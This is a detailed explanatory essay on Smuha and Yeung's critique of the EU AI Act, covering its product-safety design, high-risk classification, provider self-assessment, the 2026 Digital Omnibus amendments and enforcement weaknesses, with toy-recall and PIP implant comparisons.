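# Smuha and Yeung's critique of the EU AI Act: "Beyond Motherhood and Apple Pie?"

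## What did Smuha and Yeung set out to judge?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, call it the first omnibus AI regulation in the world. The Act bans a few practices outright and allows "high-risk" systems only if they meet set requirements. A system counts as high-risk either because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers (Annex I) or because Annex III lists its use, such as screening job applicants. Most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. Fewer duties fall on deployers, who use a system under their own authority for non-private purposes.

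Lawmakers wanted the Act to create a single European market for AI and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, meaning the rights in the EU Charter, such as privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial. In *The European Union's AI Act*, a book chapter of February 2025, Smuha and Yeung ask whether the Act, as designed, can deliver that protection. They doubt it can, because the Act leaves many of the critical decisions to AI providers without adequate oversight or effective redress. In their view, its principles are therefore "likely to remain primarily aspirational".

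The chapter's subtitle, "Beyond Motherhood and Apple Pie?", refers to an American idiom for things that nobody would oppose. Democracy, fundamental rights and the rule of law are such things, so a legislator risks little by endorsing them. Smuha and Yeung don't dispute these principles, and they credit the EU with accepting that AI needs binding law, but they doubt the mechanisms meant to put the principles into effect.

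### The authors and their part in the story

Cambridge University Press published the chapter online on 6 February 2025, free to read, in a handbook on the law, ethics and policy of AI that Smuha edited. The University of Birmingham's record lists *The European Union's AI Act* at pages 228 to 258. The latest date in the chapter's footnotes is 2 August 2024, the day after the Act entered into force, so Smuha and Yeung were judging the Act before anyone had applied it.

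Nathalie Smuha is a legal scholar and philosopher at KU Leuven in Belgium. Karen Yeung is a professor of law, ethics and informatics at the University of Birmingham. Both worked on the preparations for the Act through the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, convened in 2018. The group had 52 members, about half from industry and the rest from universities and civil society. Yeung was a member, and Smuha coordinated the group until July 2019. They disclose this in a footnote, which also mentions others' complaints that industry had too many seats and that the Commission had asked only for voluntary guidelines. They write that the Commission passed over the group's advice, which they had helped prepare.

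Smuha wrote most of the history and the account of the Act's contents, drawing on her book *Algorithmic Rule by Law*. Yeung wrote most of the part on monitoring and enforcement, drawing heavily on a keynote speech she gave in Melbourne on 12 September 2022. Their verdict depends mostly on the enforcement argument, which therefore began as criticism of a draft of the Act. Smuha and Yeung maintain that the draft's enforcement flaws passed into the final Act unchanged.

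### From ethics guidelines to product law

Smuha and Yeung start in 2018, when the Commission published a strategy to raise investment in AI and speed its uptake. Europe lagged behind the United States and China, and public distrust of technology firms was growing, especially after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the alleged manipulation of voters through targeted political advertising. The Commission decided to make "European values" a selling point. It did not yet want a new law, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was only just taking effect and nobody in Brussels wanted to present it as already out of date. Industry was also warning that legislation would stifle innovation. So the Commission asked the expert group for voluntary guidelines for companies.

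The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. Trustworthy AI, in its definition, is lawful, ethical and robust, but the Guidelines deal only with the ethical and the robust. They set out seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental wellbeing
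- accountability

Two months later the group went further in a set of policy recommendations, which attracted much less notice. It called for new legal safeguards, graded by the risk to society as well as to individuals, and for a precautionary approach to applications that threaten substantial harm. It said that public bodies should have to follow the Guidelines, and that the Commission should consider compulsory fundamental rights assessments for companies, along with oversight before a system goes into use and effective redress. Within weeks Ursula von der Leyen, then the Commission's President-elect, promised legislation, though Smuha and Yeung do not claim that the recommendations led to her promise.

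Smuha and Yeung trace the product-safety model to the Commission's White Paper of February 2020. The Commission drew on the seven requirements for new duties on high-risk systems. To enforce these duties, it suggested a conformity assessment modelled on existing EU product rules, which would check that a system met the requirements before it was sold or used. The Commission largely overlooked the group's advice on protecting fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it ignored the call for precaution. Its approach would treat an AI system as a stand-alone product, like a toy, a measuring instrument or a fertiliser. Smuha and Yeung object that AI often works within a larger system of people and institutions. For example, a program that ranks benefit claims can do harm because of how an office relies on it, even if the software performs as described.

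The proposal of April 2021 kept this foundation. It added outright bans, which restored some of the lost precaution, but gave no rights to the people on whom AI systems are used. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, asked for a narrower definition of AI and for exceptions covering national security and research. It also wanted to let providers judge whether their systems on the high-risk list really posed a high risk. Parliament's position of June 2023 mostly sought stronger protections, including remedies for individuals, compulsory assessments of the impact on fundamental rights, and stricter duties for general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. But Parliament agreed to let providers make that judgment about risk. It also inserted references to democracy and the rule of law, which Smuha and Yeung dismiss as "little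 more than rhetorical flourishes". The EU adopted the Act in spring 2024, after three years of bargaining over definitions, lists and exceptions in which neither the Council nor Parliament tried to replace the product-safety design.

### How European product-safety law works

The design predates the AI debate by decades. Under what lawyers now call the Old Approach, public authorities wrote detailed technical legislation for products, which was unwieldy and hindered trade. In 1979 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the French liqueur Cassis de Dijon, that goods lawfully sold in one member state should in principle move freely to the others. The New Approach of 1985 built on that idea. Legislators would set only "essential requirements", such as that a product must be safe, and leave the technical detail to three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Member states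 still did not trust one another's checks, so in 1989 and 1990 the EU added common procedures for conformity assessment. The New Legislative Framework of 2008 tightened the supervision of markets and of the organisations that certify products, and supplied a template for later product laws.

EU law sets essential requirements for products such as toys. A harmonised standard, which a European standards body has written at the Commission's request and the EU has cited in its Official Journal, turns these requirements into specifications. If a toy maker follows the standard, the law presumes that the toy meets the requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. The maker checks the toy, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on it, and shops anywhere in the EU may then sell it. The mark is the maker's own declaration, and no public authority has approved the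 toy. For some sensitive products, the law also requires a check by a notified body, an independent and usually private organisation. National market surveillance authorities can investigate products already on sale and order their correction or withdrawal.

The AI Act gives the provider of a high-risk system roughly the same role that a toy maker has under Europe's product-safety rules. Kaminski and Selbst, explaining the law to American readers, also find the product-safety regime at its core, so this is not only the critics' reading. The dispute is over whether rules designed for goods can protect people from discrimination or an unfair trial.

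### Why Article 114 pulls the Act this way

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and they give it no general power to protect fundamental rights. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows measures for the establishment and functioning of the internal market. Lawmakers who rely on it have to show that they are removing obstacles to trade, for instance by replacing diverging national rules with a single set. Product-safety law, which courts and companies already know, does this by setting common requirements and allowing products that meet them to circulate. The Act also draws on Article 16, which concerns data protection, for certain rules on the police use of biometric data.

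Smuha and Yeung rank the Act's aims accordingly, with harmonisation and the removal of trade barriers ahead of the protection of citizens. They are unsure whether the two articles can support rules on AI in the public sector, or aims unrelated to the market, and they warn that a court might annul parts of the Act for that reason. For example, when a police force uses software to estimate who will reoffend, the company that supplied the software is trading in a market, but the police are not.

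Lawmakers have since gone further in this direction. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and cites Article 114 alone as its specific legal basis. Among other things, it bans AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that foreseeably produce such material because they lack reasonable safeguards. The preamble defends the ban mainly on grounds of human dignity, privacy and the rights of the child. The legislature plainly believes that it can use a power to regulate the market for such aims, but that belief does not bind the Court of Justice, and Smuha and Yeung's doubt will remain unresolved until the Court rules.

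### What the authors asked for in 2021

Smuha and Yeung had both put their objections to the Commission while the text could still be changed. In August 2021, Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues (2021) responded to the proposal with *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI*. Yeung was one of the seven signatories and headed the Birmingham research group behind the paper. They took up the "lawful" part of trustworthy AI, which the Guidelines had left aside. They argued that a law on AI should protect fundamental rights by placing responsibility for harm where it belongs, uphold the rule of law through effective enforcement, and support democracy by giving the public information and a say. They welcomed the binding rules, the bans and the planned public database of high-risk systems, but warned that the enforcement scheme might amount to "little more than self-regulation".

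Their recommendations fill five pages. The table sets some of the main ones against the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Request in 2021 | The Act in 2024 |
|---|---|
| A ban on emotion recognition by police and other public bodies with coercive power | A ban in workplaces and schools only; high-risk status elsewhere |
| Power for the Commission to add new areas to the high-risk list | Power to add uses within the eight existing areas, but no new areas |
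| Independent checks before use for more kinds of high-risk system | Among Annex III systems, compulsory only for certain biometric ones |
| A complaints procedure before national authorities | Granted |
| A right of redress for people subjected to non-compliant systems | No such right, though some decisions carry a right to an explanation |
| A say for affected people in which remaining risks are acceptable | No such say; the provider makes the judgment |

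They also wanted providers to explain in plain language why any interference with a fundamental right was necessary and proportionate, and they wanted public-interest groups to help write the technical standards. Smuha and Morandini also object, in *Trustworthy AI through regulation?*, an essay on the same draft, that the Commission was outsourcing political choices to standards bodies that are "anything but democratic". They add that AI can damage elections or the courts in ways that individual rights don't capture.

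Smuha and colleagues conceded that the proposal's legal basis might not permit everything they asked for, and urged the Commission to put the rest in another law. This matters for the later verdict because some of what Smuha and Yeung find missing from the Act may lie beyond what Article 114 allows. To that extent, their complaint is as much about the EU's limited powers as about the Act's drafters. But that limit does not explain everything in the table. Independent checks before sale are already a normal part of EU product law, and the legislature could have required them for more AI systems within the model it had chosen.

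### The new timetable

In 2024 Smuha and Yeung expected evidence of the Act's effectiveness to start arriving at the end of 2026, because most of its provisions were due to apply from that August. The Digital Omnibus has pushed this back. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Niestadt (2026) says the Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025 and reports delays in appointing national authorities and publishing standards. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun.

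The Act's requirements for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices and lifts, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The delay does not affect the original bans, which have applied since 2 February 2025. Smuha and Yeung examine the high-risk requirements more closely than any other part of the Act, so nobody will be able to test their forecast against the working regime before 2028.

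Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant start date is exempt from the new duties unless its design later changes significantly. If one unit was sold in time, the exemption covers every later unit of the same type and model. A company that sells its first copy of a recruitment program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged to private employers indefinitely. If a system is intended for use by public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. That later deadline applies only to older systems, so a program for deciding benefit claims that first reaches the market in 2028 must comply from the outset.

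Critics of the Omnibus disagree about what was wrong with the original Act. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a joint analysis by several European organisations, condemns the reopening of the law before some of its most important safeguards had begun to apply. *AI Omnibus*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), describes the Omnibus as deregulation under the guise of simplification. By contrast, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic changes that gave Brussels more time.

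## Which AI systems does the Act cover, and which escape it?

The Act applies to providers that bring AI to the EU market, wherever they are based, and to deployers in the EU. It also applies to firms outside the EU if anyone uses their system's output in the EU, so it covers an Indian company whose AI ranks job applicants for a Belgian employer.

The system must also count as AI. Lawmakers modelled their definition on that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The definition covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Smuha and Yeung suspect that the word "infers" leaves out programs that only follow hand-written rules, although these can do a lot of harm. If a benefits office flags likely fraudsters with a fixed points formula, the Act might not apply, and the courts will have to settle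 whether it does.

The Commission calls the Act "risk-based", meaning that the duties it imposes grow with the risk an AI system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights. Smuha and Yeung count five tiers.

| Tier | What the Act does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Bans the practice | Harvesting faces from the internet indiscriminately to build a recognition database |
| High risk | Sets requirements | Software that filters job applications |
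| General-purpose AI models | Requires documentation and a copyright policy, and more for models with "systemic risk" | The language model behind a chatbot |
| Limited risk | Requires openness about the use of AI | A customer-service chatbot |
| Everything else | Adds no duties | A spam filter |

The tiers can overlap. If a chatbot interviews job applicants, its provider must make sure they know they are talking to a machine and must also meet the high-risk requirements.

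Smuha and Yeung find this notion of risk rather narrow. Article 1 mentions democracy and the rule of law as part of fundamental rights, but the tests for adding a use to the high-risk list or exempting a system from it don't mention them separately. Smuha and Yeung mostly note exceptions in the limited-risk tier. For example, a publisher need not label an AI-written article if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

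### Security, defence and research

Under Article 2 of the final text (Council of the European Union, 2024), the Act does not apply to AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by intelligence agencies or private contractors. Smuha and Yeung warn that this leaves very weak protection in one of the most intrusive fields for AI. The EU could not have closed this gap completely, because its treaties leave national security to the member states. But the exemption does not cover other uses of the same system. If an intelligence service shares a face-matching system with the ordinary police, the police use still falls under the Act.

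The Act also leaves out systems built solely for scientific research, and the testing of any system before it goes on the market. Smuha and Yeung object that many troubling research projects fall outside the remit of university ethics committees. They don't mention that the exclusion for pre-market testing does not cover real-world trials, such as a company trying out an unreleased product on passengers in a railway station.

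### What the Act bans

Article 5 of the 2024 text bans eight practices, including harmful manipulation, some kinds of social scoring, and predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality. Smuha and Yeung's main complaints concern emotion recognition and live facial recognition.

Smuha and Yeung consider emotion recognition deeply problematic everywhere, but the Act bans it only in workplaces and education. A shop may still use cameras to read its customers' moods, subject to the high-risk requirements and a duty to inform customers. The ban also has an exception for medical and safety reasons, which the chapter omits.

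Live facial recognition by police in public places divided the legislators. The Commission proposed a ban with three exceptions, Parliament wanted no exceptions, and the final negotiations restored them. Police may use the technology:

- to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
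- to find someone suspected of a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

A judge or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police may start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. The member state must also have passed a law allowing such use, so the ban remains in force in any country that has not passed one.

Smuha and Yeung worry that these exceptions will lead cities to install suitable cameras, which the police can later use more widely. The wording of Article 5 supports this concern. Most of its bans cover both selling and using a system, but this one covers only use. A company may therefore sell the equipment, and a city may install it, before any judge has approved a search. The ban also does not apply to matching faces in recorded footage, which the Act classifies as high-risk instead.

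The bans that the Digital Omnibus added, on child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual images, apply from 2 December 2026. The ban on sexual images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people. A deployer breaks either ban only by using a system to make such material deliberately. Providers face a broader test, because they are liable for what people can foreseeably make with a system that lacks reasonable safeguards, as well as for what they intend it to make. Elsewhere in the Act, classification depends largely on a system's "intended purpose", which the provider states in its own instructions and sales material. Under that test alone, an image generator sold for advertising would escape the bans.

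### The high-risk list

Annex III lists high-risk uses under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses named under a heading count. In education, for instance, the list includes software that marks exams or detects cheating, but not software that plans timetables.

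The Commission can add a use to the list if it belongs under an existing heading and is at least as risky as the uses already there. It can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk. It has to review the list every year, but only Parliament and the Council can change the headings. A social media feed that damages teenagers' health fits none of the eight headings, so the Commission could not add it however strong the evidence became.

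A list provides legal certainty. A company can look up its product and know its duties before it spends money on development, and a regulator does not have to prove that exam-marking software is risky. But as Smuha and Yeung point out, any list will miss some harmful systems and catch some harmless ones. Annex III covers software that prices life and health insurance, for example, but not motor insurance, while a tool that only converts CVs into a common format could fall under the recruitment heading.

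Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, objects to fixed categories for a different reason. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he supports risk-based regulation but argues that important parts of the Act do not follow it. Truly risk-based rules, in his view, would weigh a system's benefits against its risks, rely on empirical evidence, and classify systems case by case. He thinks the Act contains enough tools to correct this, including Article 7, which requires the Commission to consider both documented harm and likely benefits when it adds a use to the high-risk list. But if providers are the ones who classify each case, Ebers's remedy adds to the discretion that Smuha and Yeung distrust.

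They add that the list's gaps are "in principle not addressable through national legislation", because the Act aims at maximum harmonisation, which means that national laws may not add to the common rules. However, Article 2(11) permits laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI, and Article 5(5) permits stricter limits on remote biometric identification. So a government could strengthen employees' rights against AI monitoring, but would find it much harder to impose the Act's high-risk requirements on motor insurers.

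An AI system in the regulated products of Annex I is high-risk if it is the product itself or a "safety component", and if EU law requires a third-party conformity assessment for the product. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, but only modestly, because a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger people. In a lift, software that stops the doors from closing on someone qualifies because its purpose is to prevent injury, but software that only shortens waiting times does not if its failure would endanger no one. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the direct scope of most of the Act, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the separate law on machinery.

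### How providers can exempt themselves

Lawmakers dealt with the harmless systems on the list through Article 6(3). In Smuha and Yeung's summary, providers can "self-assess whether their system truly poses a significant risk", and the high-risk requirements apply only if it does. The law is stricter than that. A listed system is high-risk by default, and to escape, it must be intended for at least one of four kinds of work:

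- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into set categories
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished, such as polishing the wording of a letter
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as a sudden change in a teacher's marking, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment, such as translating the documents in a file

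A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance to predict how well they will work. A program that scores applicants on their likely performance therefore cannot use the exemption, however minor a role its provider claims for it.

A provider who relies on the exemption must document the assessment before the system goes on the market, show it to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. Smuha and Yeung mention the duties to justify and register in their footnotes. They also write, incorrectly, that Article 6 gives the Commission a procedure for challenging a provider's justification. Article 6 lets the Commission change the four conditions for everyone, but it is the national market surveillance authorities that can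 overrule an individual provider, under Article 80.

Much will depend on how authorities interpret the conditions. The European Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance and published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the draft says the conditions should be read narrowly, and a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class simply by requiring human involvement. The law firm Freshfields adds that when several AI agents work together on a listed use, only separable parts with purely procedural or preparatory functions may stay outside that class.

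Outsiders can learn from the database that a provider has claimed the exemption. In 2025 the Commission proposed to drop registration for exempted systems, but Parliament and the Council refused and kept it in a simplified form, according to the law firm Cooley. Providers no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where the system is available. Entries for systems used in policing, migration and border control are not public. Smuha and Yeung therefore overstate how freely a provider can leave the high-risk class, but they are right that the provider decides first and that no authority has to approve the decision.

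### Who must assess the impact on fundamental rights

The provider's classification also affects deployers. Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system from Annex III. If the provider has exempted the system, this duty does not apply.

Smuha and Yeung say two groups must do the assessment: public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page gives education, healthcare and housing as examples. The legal text, on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, extends the duty to anyone who uses AI to score people's credit or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. This includes ordinary banks and insurers, which the chapter's summary leaves out. Most private employers have no such duty, even if they use high-risk software to decide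 whom to hire or dismiss. Article 27 also exempts systems for critical infrastructure, such as those that help run water and power networks.

The deployer has to describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people may be affected and what specific harms they face. It must also set out who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority. However, Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the deployer must abandon its plan, and it does not require the deployer to consult the people affected.

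Smuha and Yeung expect the assessment to become a box-ticking exercise, because the Commission's AI Office is to supply a questionnaire with an automated tool so that deployers can comply "in a simplified manner". That is a lot to infer from one phrase, since a short form can still contain hard questions. But the Omnibus has made the assessment lighter by letting deployers refer to, or copy in, relevant parts of the data protection assessment they have done under the GDPR. This avoids duplication, but an assessment written about personal data may contain little about, for example, a family that wrongly loses its housing benefit.

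### The threshold for "systemic risk"

All providers of general-purpose AI models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The Act presumes a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that put it in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps such as addition or multiplication).

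Smuha and Yeung describe this as a threshold for the size of the training data. That is a mistake, because the amount of computation also depends on the size of the model. A common rule of thumb is:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct it. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the Act's threshold of 10^25. Doubling the tokens would raise the total to about 1.3 × 10^25 and put the model above the threshold. A developer could also cross it by keeping the original 15 trillion tokens and enlarging the model to about 112 billion parameters.

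The mistake does not defeat their objection. They call the threshold arbitrary because many models below it can pose systemic risks, though they name none. They also cite the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, who observed in 2023 that the industry was moving towards smaller but more powerful models. The amount of computation used to train a model does not measure the danger it poses. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities with less computation, so a fixed threshold will miss more of the models that pose systemic risks.

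The Act allows for this in several ways. The threshold creates only a presumption, and a provider above it may argue that its model is an exception. A model below it still belongs in the class if evaluations show high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It must adjust the threshold when technical progress requires it, and publish a list of the models in the class. Smuha and Yeung acknowledge most of these powers in a footnote, but doubt that the rules will last.

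Another difficulty is that the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. As the leading models improve, an older model can stop meeting this definition without becoming any safer. The Commission could still designate it if its impact, rather than its capabilities, were equivalent.

Smuha and Yeung also object that the Act's systemic-risk category covers only general-purpose models, although much simpler systems can do damage on the same scale. If every welfare office in a country relied on one faulty scoring program, the harm would be widespread. Yet the program could count as high-risk at most, and it might not count as AI at all if it only followed hand-written rules.

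## Who checks that a high-risk system complies?

No public authority has to approve a high-risk system before it goes on sale. In most cases the provider itself checks that the system complies. Smuha and Yeung consider this the Act's central weakness. They call it "meta-regulation", meaning that the law requires firms to set up internal controls that meet broad legal aims, and the regulator oversees those controls.

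The rationale is that one set of detailed rules cannot suit every firm, and that firms understand their own systems best. The company that built a CV-screening tool knows what data the tool was trained on and where it tends to fail, while an inspector would have to learn this from scratch. But the provider pays for extra testing, while the tool's mistakes harm the applicants it wrongly rejects, so the two may disagree about how much testing is enough.

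Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and decide for itself whether the residual risk is "acceptable". Smuha and Yeung find Article 9(3) ambiguous because it limits these duties to risks that the provider can reduce through design or by giving users information. This could mean that the provider may ignore any other risk, or that a system with an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce may not go on sale at all. They think the second reading fits the Act's purpose better.

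Smuha and Yeung conclude that public authorities are "twice-removed" from the real checking. The authorities examine the provider's controls more than the system, and only after the system has reached the market.

### One CV-screening tool, from the workshop to the complaint

Suppose a French start-up builds a program that scores job applicants on their likely performance, and first sells it in 2028 to a private Belgian employer. The program profiles people, so the start-up cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption.

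Before selling the tool, the start-up follows the "internal control" procedure in Annex VI. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, examines its technical documentation to see whether the tool meets the requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match that documentation. The start-up itself decides whether the tool passes. No outsider has to see the result at this stage, so none can contest it. The Act has always let small and medium-sized firms provide simpler documentation. The Omnibus also lets those without partner or linked companies simplify parts of their quality management, which only the very smallest firms could do before.

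Article 43(2) prescribes internal control for every Annex III system outside biometrics, so Smuha and Yeung are mistaken when they write that a provider of such a system could instead pay a notified body to assess it. The start-up can still hire a private auditor, but the certificate would have no special status under the Act.

The start-up then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in the EU database. No official has to approve the entry. A trade union could read the tool's stated purpose and instructions in the database, but not the test results behind the declaration. The start-up keeps the technical documentation for ten years in case an authority asks for it.

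Once the tool is in use, the start-up must collect and analyse information about its performance. It must report serious incidents to the authority, normally within 15 days. These include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination can count. But the start-up is the first to judge whether an incident has occurred, and the employer holds much of the evidence. The employer must also put a competent person in charge of oversight. If the employer has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must stop using the tool and alert the start-up and the authority.

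Suppose the employer rejects an applicant. It must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make such decisions. The rejected applicant can ask the employer under Article 86 for a clear explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that significantly affect a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, which probably includes losing a job opportunity. But the employer may know little about how the tool works, and Article 86 does not require it to reconsider. The article also does not entitle her to see how the tool scored other people, which she may need to prove discrimination.

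Under Article 85 she can also complain to the market surveillance authority. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can do this, so a union could complain on behalf of applicants who don't know their rights. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not require it to investigate her case or give her a decision. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a data protection authority must tell a complainant the outcome of her complaint, and she can go to court if she hears nothing for three months. If the market surveillance authority does act against the start-up, the Act normally gives the start-up, but not the applicant, a right to be heard first.

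She may get more help elsewhere. She can sue the employer under equality law, and a national equality body can request the tool's documentation under Article 77. The Omnibus routes these requests through the market surveillance authority, but equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask a company directly.

### The comparison with medicines

Smuha and Yeung contrast this with how the EU regulates medicines. To sell a new medicine across the EU, a company submits its trial results to the European Medicines Agency, whose scientific committee weighs the benefits against the risks. The Commission then grants or refuses permission. A medicine is kept from patients if the evidence for it is too weak, but a CV-screening tool with weak evidence can be used on applicants until an authority steps in. For this reason, they call the AI regime permissive rather than precautionary.

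The medicines system also relies on trials that companies run and pay for, although public experts examine the results before the drug goes on sale. This system would be hard to copy for hiring software, because employers disagree about what makes a good recruit, while doctors can usually agree on what counts as recovery. A provider may also update its software every month. These difficulties are reasons to doubt that a single approval would establish much about whether the software complies, but they don't justify trusting the provider's own assessment.

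### Two legal claims that need correcting

Smuha and Yeung overstate the Act's strictness when they write that providers of biometric identification systems must undergo assessment by a notified body. Under Article 43(1), a provider of a biometric system may choose internal control, which means assessing the system itself, if it has applied harmonised standards or the "common specifications" that the Commission can adopt in their place. It needs a notified body if no such standards exist or if it has applied only part of them. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. So once suitable standards exist, a company that applies them in full could put a face-recognition system on the market without any outside assessment.

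Their other claim makes the Act look weaker than it is. They describe market surveillance authorities as merely reacting to suspicion, and write that an authority can evaluate a system only if it has "sufficient reasons to consider an AI system to present a risk". Those words come from Article 79(2), which says when an authority *must* evaluate a system but does not forbid other checks.

Article 74 also applies the EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation 2019/1020, to AI systems. Article 11 of that regulation requires authorities to carry out appropriate checks "on an adequate scale", choosing their targets according to risk. Complaints are only one of the factors they consider. They can open investigations on their own initiative, inspect premises without warning and obtain samples under a false identity. The AI Act also gives them access to training data and, as a last resort,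 source code.

Authorities therefore have a duty to look for breaches, but it covers only systems already on the market, and the word "adequate" doesn't specify a number. A provider's financial incentive to comply depends heavily on the odds of a check. For most companies, the fine for breaching the high-risk requirements can be up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Suppose proper testing costs €200,000 and the likely fine is €2 million. A provider that cared only about money would pay for the testing only if it thought the chance of a fine was above 10%. The chance could be far lower if a government has only a few inspectors.

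### What toy recalls can show

Smuha and Yeung first cite a 2018 study by Derek Larson and Sara Jordan as evidence that self-certification fails. The study compared toy recalls in the EU and the United States. Makers can certify their own toys in the EU, but in the United States an approved laboratory must test every toy intended for children of 12 and under, as Murray (2024) told a congressional commission. According to Smuha and Yeung, the study found that recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU over a two-year period.

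In *The Approach to Safety of Children's Toys*, Ismail, Wan Haniff and colleagues (2020) summarise the same study differently, reporting ten times as many recalls in the EU over five years. They explain that Larson and Jordan took the recalls from each side's official alert system and counted only toys made in China, to reduce the effect of different trading patterns. The gap is large in both summaries, but its cause is less clear.

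A recall requires a dangerous toy and somebody who finds it. In simple terms:

recalls = dangerous toys on sale × share that someone detects

If both markets had 1,000 dangerous types of toy, and European authorities found 200 while American authorities found 20, Europe would record ten times as many recalls even though toys were equally safe in both markets. NYPIRG (2025), a New York consumer group, also warns against using recall numbers to measure toy safety.

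The details are consistent with both explanations. Ismail and colleagues report that 80 to 93% of the European recalls concerned phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic and may harm health, compared with a single recall under the equivalent American ban. Laboratory tests may have kept such toys out of American shops, or American officials may have seldom looked for phthalates once toys were on sale.

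American officials also seized more than 745,000 toys at ports in the 2017 fiscal year, almost half of them because of excessive lead, according to Ismail and colleagues. Toys seized at a port are never recalled, so part of the American advantage may come from public inspectors rather than private laboratories. According to GAO's *Opportunities to Strengthen Oversight of Toxic Substances in Children's Products* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, port examinations include screening products for lead with handheld devices and checking the laboratory paperwork. But GAO also found that the US safety regulator had no plan to ensure accurate laboratory data and could do more to assess the risks posed by the laboratories it approves.

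The European side of the comparison also includes third-party checks. The European Commission lists examination by a notified body as one of two routes to market for toys. Under the 2009 directive in force during the study, a maker could certify its own toy only if it followed harmonised standards covering all the relevant safety requirements. The AI Act treats biometric systems in much the same way.

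The toy study is consistent with Smuha and Yeung's argument, but it doesn't prove that outside testing caused the difference. A better test would be to buy random samples of toys in both markets and send them to the same laboratory. Smuha and Yeung also mention older research that found higher rates of worker injury under self-assessment. Injuries are a more direct measure of harm than recalls, but Smuha and Yeung give no figures.

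### The PIP implants

Smuha and Yeung's other main example is Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer that filled its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical grade that EU law required. They put the number of women affected at about 40,000 in France and possibly ten times more in Europe and worldwide. The French figure may be too high, since the French government put it at about 30,000 in 2011, when it advised women to have the implants removed.

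The implants carried the CE mark, and a reputable German notified body had certified them. EU rules let manufacturers choose how they would be inspected. PIP chose "full quality assurance", under which the certifier audited the company's quality management system but did not have to inspect the implants. PIP concealed the cheap silicone from the auditors, and a French court convicted its founder of fraud in 2013. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under those rules to make unannounced visits or examine devices, though they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply.

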